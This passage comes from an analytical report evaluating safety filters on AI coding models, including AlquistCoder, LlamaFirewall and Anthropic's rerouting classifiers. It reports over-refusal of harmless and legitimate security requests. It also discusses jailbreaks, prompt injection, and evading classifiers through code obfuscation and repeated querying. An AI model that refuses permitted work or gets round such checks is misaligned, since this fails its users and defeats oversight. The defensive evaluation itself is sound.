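The output guardrail never blocks an answer. It looks for unintended flaws, so it may not flag a malicious program that works as its author intended. The input guardrail is mainly responsible for stopping malicious use. It was trained on about 220,000 samples of user messages, including disguised requests and conversations in which the harmful aim emerges only from several messages together.

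The input guardrail blocked 95% of the requests from Kobza and colleagues' own automated attacker, but only 14.5% of the red teams' requests in the tournaments. It labelled another 4.5% of the red teams' requests as sensitive and let the remaining 81% through. The 14.5% does not measure recall, because Kobza and colleagues do not report how many requests the guardrail should have blocked. They explain that the red teams mostly asked for ordinary programs that are easy to write insecurely, and that the model could answer many of these requests safely. The 95% probably overstates the guardrail's performance, because their attacker mostly asked for malicious help openly.

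The output guardrail was 88% accurate on code from the tournaments, with a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 34%. If v is the share of vulnerable samples, these figures imply

$$0.10\,(1-v) + 0.34\,v = 0.12$$

so v is about 8%, although rounding allows anything from 4% to 12%. A program that never flagged anything would have been about 92% accurate. Of the samples that the guardrail flagged, fewer than half were vulnerable. Its labels came from CodeGuru, an Amazon tool that analyses code without running it, and CodeGuru had also helped to label the training data. The figures therefore measure agreement with one tool, much as the rule-based labels did for scam tokens.

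On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, the guardrails raised the share of secure answers to coding instructions from 92.59% to 94.01%, but they also raised the share of legitimate security requests refused from 3.87% to 12.0%. On these numbers alone, the small gain in security doesn't justify the extra refusals, though neither test measures how many malicious requests the input guardrail stopped. Most of the improvement in code security came from training the coding model. PurpCode also builds safety into training, and its model wrote secure code for 77.6% of red-team prompts, compared with 57.3% for the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4, again with CodeGuru as the judge.

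AlquistCoder has since become smaller. CIIRC (2025), the Czech institute behind it, released an open model in December 2025. The journal article *AlquistCoder* (Kobza, Černý and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 3.8 billion parameters and presents training on synthetic data as the main source of its safety.

### CodeShield and LlamaFirewall

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source set of three guardrails for AI agents, which Meta uses in production. PromptGuard 2 detects jailbreaks, or attempts to get a model past its safeguards. Agent Alignment Checks inspect an agent's reasoning for signs that somebody has diverted it from its task. CodeShield, which is not a language model, scans the code that an agent writes.

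CodeShield uses text patterns and Semgrep, a tool that matches patterns in the structure of code. According to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), it had 96% precision and 79% recall on a labelled set of insecure code completions. Structural patterns can ignore spacing and many variable names, so layout changes should affect CodeShield less than data-flow changes, but no published test seems to confirm this.

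The same guide reports that LlamaFirewall cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, while the agent's score for useful work fell from 47.7% to 42.7%. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, so the result doesn't show how well LlamaFirewall detects malicious code. Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* describes malicious code detection as only a possible extension of the project. The June 2026 guide shows how to connect the guardrails to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, so that a script can scan and block an action before the agent carries it out.

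### Rerouting to a weaker model

Anthropic handled flagged requests differently when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 can also be set to refuse such requests. At launch, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

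Participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards, in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. In an outside partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many requests the partner tested, and real users can spread an attack over several messages.

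Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government placed export controls on it, following a report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic gives no figure for this increase, so the effect on ordinary users is unclear.

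Rerouting does little more than deny a user the stronger model's extra ability. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers keep rerouting those tasks to Opus 4.8. Rerouting makes sense for difficult exploits. But weaker models can easily write a simple scam token, so rerouting such a request would help only if the weaker model refused it.

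### Tests with malicious requests

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* cites research showing that disguised malicious requests can get past keyword-based defences and simple classifiers. Testers need a suitable collection of these requests before they can measure how well a filter handles them.

*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) combined eight existing collections into a bank of 6,675 prompts. Five language models then classified each prompt as a request for working code or for knowledge expressed in words. The majority chose code for 4,748 prompts and knowledge for 1,923, and four remained undecided. A model might refuse to write a keylogger but explain how one works, and a single refusal rate would hide that difference.

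Young and Moody report the judges' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. On the prompts that all five judges labelled, P_o was 0.904 and kappa was 0.767, so P_e was about 0.59. Kappa is misleading when nearly every prompt belongs to one class. On ASTRA, where 1,993 of 1,995 prompts ask for code, the judges agreed 92.5% of the time, yet kappa was slightly below zero.

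The first version of the bank, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), had 1,554 code prompts and a different panel of judges. The two panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts they shared, which is good evidence that the line between code and knowledge is stable. Nobody asked the judges whether the prompts were malicious, so their agreement is not evidence of malice. The 1,377 prompts from the Scam2Prompt collection look like innocent requests from developers, and the harm arises when a model includes a fraudulent web address in its code. Refusing such requests would often be wrong, and checking the generated code would be more useful.

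*Code as a Weapon* doesn't test how coding models respond to the prompts. The prompt bank also lacks a matching set of harmless requests, so it can't be used on its own to measure false positives.

Young and Moody's study produced one accidental result about a filter. The provider that hosted one of the judges rejected 123 prompts every time, apparently under its content policy. Of these, 115 came from a collection of 520 openly harmful requests (22% of the collection). The provider rejected only eight of the other 6,155 prompts (0.1%), and none from ASTRA or Scam2Prompt, whose prompts give a legitimate pretext or state no harmful aim. The pattern fits a filter that responds to overt wording. But Young and Moody had sent each prompt inside a harmless request to classify it, so letting it through was reasonable, and the openly harmful collection also covers subjects other than malware.

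Results are mixed on whether models refuse malicious requests more often when they are written in words or involve code. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen prompt collections. In RMCBench, from 2024, eleven models refused 40.36% of malicious requests made in words but only 11.52% of those that supplied code to work on. In RedCode, 19 models tested as agents rejected risky instructions more often when they were written in code than in ordinary language. The tasks differ too much to show which form is harder to catch, and the models are now old.

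Nobody seems to have published a test of a deployed safety filter on the same code before and after behaviour-preserving rewriting. In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on SafeCoder, a model trained to write secure code. When they rephrased a prompt as a student might, the share of secure answers fell from 89.0% to 86.3%, which they call minor sensitivity. The new prompt also named a programming tool that the original didn't, so the drop may not come from the phrasing alone.

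### Conditions for a comparison

Without a direct test of filters, conclusions about them must rest partly on experiments with contract classifiers and other code models. How far those experiments apply depends on how similar a filter's conditions are, which differs between code that users supply and code that the model writes.

| Condition | Contract classifier | Filter on user-supplied code | Filter on model-written code |
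|---|---|---|---|
| Information besides the code | usually none | request and conversation | request and conversation |
| Author of the code | possibly a scammer | the user or a third party | the model |
| Testing on a private copy | possible if the classifier is public | possible if the filter is public | possible if the filter is public |
| Compiling or running the code | normally possible | often impossible for fragments | possible for complete programs |
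| Definition of harm | fixed categories of code | depends on purpose and permission | depends on purpose and permission |

A filter's clearest advantage is the extra information it gets from the conversation. If a user states a harmful purpose, renaming variables in an attached file doesn't change that statement. But context can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. An earlier version of AlquistCoder refused 36.5% of harmless requests that followed malicious ones in the same conversation, and further training reduced this to 1.7%.

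A user who supplies code may have disguised it, just as the author of a scam token might. The user may also be an analyst trying to understand obfuscated malware they found, so the obfuscation reveals little about their intentions. When the model writes the code, it chooses the names and structure, and a user can influence these only through requests that the filter can also check. If the user disguises the code after receiving it, the output filter has already run, and detecting the disguised code is left to malware scanners.

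Private testing favours the attacker in both settings. An attacker with a copy of a filter can try any number of versions without anyone noticing, and anyone can do this with LlamaFirewall's guardrails because they are open source. With a hosted filter, every attempt goes through the operator's service. The most successful search in the study by Du and colleagues needed about 1,600 queries per program, which would be conspicuous from a single account. Anthropic tells users when a filter has acted. This shows an attacker which attempts failed, but silent rerouting would leave honest users wondering why the answers had become worse.

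A filter on user-supplied code often can't rely on compilation to normalise its input, because many fragments don't compile. Complete programs are easier to compile, and a coding agent may run its own output anyway.

The biggest difference is in how harm is defined. Anthropic's classifiers sort cyber requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. In a later post, Anthropic explains that whether a high-risk use is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The same code can break into a system as part of a paid security test or a crime. Anthropic also excludes scams, general crypto crime and wallet theft from the scope of these cyber classifiers, although separate classifiers cover some of these. Results for Fable 5's cyber safeguards therefore can't show how it would handle a request for a scam token. Operators can also revise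 their definitions, so a filter's error rates may change even if nobody tries to evade it. Anthropic, for example, later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to exempt more harmless uses.

### The case for and against transfer

Some filters are the same kind of model as the classifiers, which is the best argument for applying the classifier results to filters. AlquistCoder's guardrails and SmartIntentV2 both combine a pre-trained encoder with training on labelled text. Such a filter may be as easy to evade as the JavaScript classifier in Unit 42's experiment. A small fine-tuned filter that checks user-supplied code also performs nearly the same task as contract screening.

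A larger model may share part of the weakness. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which compares how people and language models understand obfuscated code, found that misleading names can make models give wrong answers with high confidence. The paper warns that harmless-looking names could lead a model to mistake malicious code for safe code. An operator who sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not catch these high-confidence errors.

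The best argument against applying these results to hosted filters is that the worst failures occurred under conditions a good hosted filter can avoid. The classifiers saw one program without context, and attackers could search freely for a version that evaded detection. A hosted filter can use the conversation as context, and its operator can notice repeated attempts. It may also use a much stronger model, and the best models in the translation tests by Wen and colleagues coped well with obfuscation. They also cite earlier evidence that general-purpose models can be more resilient than models specialised for code.

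A filter may also wrongly flag harmless code. If it treated obfuscated code as suspicious, as the models in Böke and Torka's small study seemed to, obfuscation would mostly inconvenience harmless users whose code looks strange. The upgrades and downgrades in the study by Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation can shift judgments in both directions at once.

The argument that code models' weakness to obfuscation carries over to safety filters seems strong for small, public filters that judge user-supplied code, and weak for request filters, which often receive no code to rewrite. Filters on model-written code fall in between. Even where the weakness probably carries over, neither the 4.76 points that CodeBERT lost on Solidity nor the 88% of verdicts that Unit 42 changed on JavaScript predicts how many malicious requests a filter would miss. The two figures come from different measures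 and different kinds of attack.

### When malicious requests are rare

As an invented example, suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious and a filter has a false positive rate of 1%. A million requests include 100 malicious ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The table shows the results with recall at 90% and with recall lowered to 60% by rewriting.

| | Recall 90% | Recall 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught | 90 | 60 |
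| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Share of flagged requests that are malicious | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Four times as many malicious requests get through, but the total number of flags falls only from 10,089 to 10,059. An operator who watched only that total would mistake the drop for ordinary variation. To notice the change, they would need to test the filter regularly with requests they know are malicious, including rewritten ones.

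Recovering the lost recall could mean flagging many more harmless requests. Suppose the operator lowers the filter's threshold until it again catches 90 of the 100 malicious requests, and the false positive rate rises to 3%. The filter would catch 30 more malicious requests and flag about 20,000 more harmless ones, or 667 for each additional catch. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the malicious requests could do and on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's safety margin, which deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, is easier to justify when a capable model still answers them. The same margin would be intolerable if each flag led to a suspended account.

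Low recall is a bigger problem when users can retry. If a user tries three versions of a malicious request and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% at 90% recall and 78% at 60% recall.

### Remedies for a whole system

Normalisation needs few resources where it works, but removing names and comments also removes accurate evidence of purpose, which a safety filter needs. English requests have no standard form to convert them to, and code fragments may be impossible to parse. An operator could have the filter judge both the original and the normalised code and flag either, but this would cause more false alarms. Asking a language model to tidy the code is riskier, because this introduced errors in the translation tests.

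Running the code in isolation lets the system observe what the program does without relying on names. A contract scanner could deploy a token on a private copy of the blockchain, buy some and try to sell it. This would expose a simple trap but could miss one that activates later, or any program that waits for a particular date or input. The method also takes time, needs strong isolation from the operator's other systems, and can't handle incomplete code. It seems best suited to complete programs that a model has just written, for which a short delay may be acceptable.

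Combining detectors can lower either kind of error, depending on the rule. Take two detectors, each with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and assume that their errors are independent. In the traffic from the earlier example, the combinations would give these results per million requests:

| Rule | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either detector does | 99 | about 19,900 |
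| Flag only if both do | 81 | about 100 |

Real detectors make many of the same mistakes. Two models that both rely on names could fail on the same renamed program, so the second would add little. Detectors that use different evidence should help more. Tessa and colleagues describe a piece of insecure code that GPT-4o and the analyser Bandit flagged but another analyser, CodeQL, missed. They recommend combining analysers, language models and execution, and requiring all of them to agree in high-stakes cases. A filter built this way would let code through only if every check passed it, so a false alarm from any one check would block safe code.

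Combining signals from all of an account's requests may be the most promising way to detect rare misuse. Suppose each malicious user sends ten malicious requests, each harmless user sends ten harmless ones, and the operator investigates any account with at least three flags. If errors are independent, a filter with only 60% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would lead the operator to investigate 98.8% of malicious accounts and about one in 8,800 harmless ones. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, nearly half of the investigated accounts would be malicious, compared with 0.6% of flagged requests.

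These figures are too optimistic because errors within an account are not independent. A professional security tester may trigger the filter every day, and a rewriting that evades the filter once will probably evade it again. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts, or may need only one answer. Still, the operator of a hosted service has information about accounts that a contract scanner lacks. Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests, though this reduces users' privacy. Its trusted access programme for cybersecurity organisations uses account information to lift some safeguards for approved users, so that a filter doesn't have to infer their intentions from the code.
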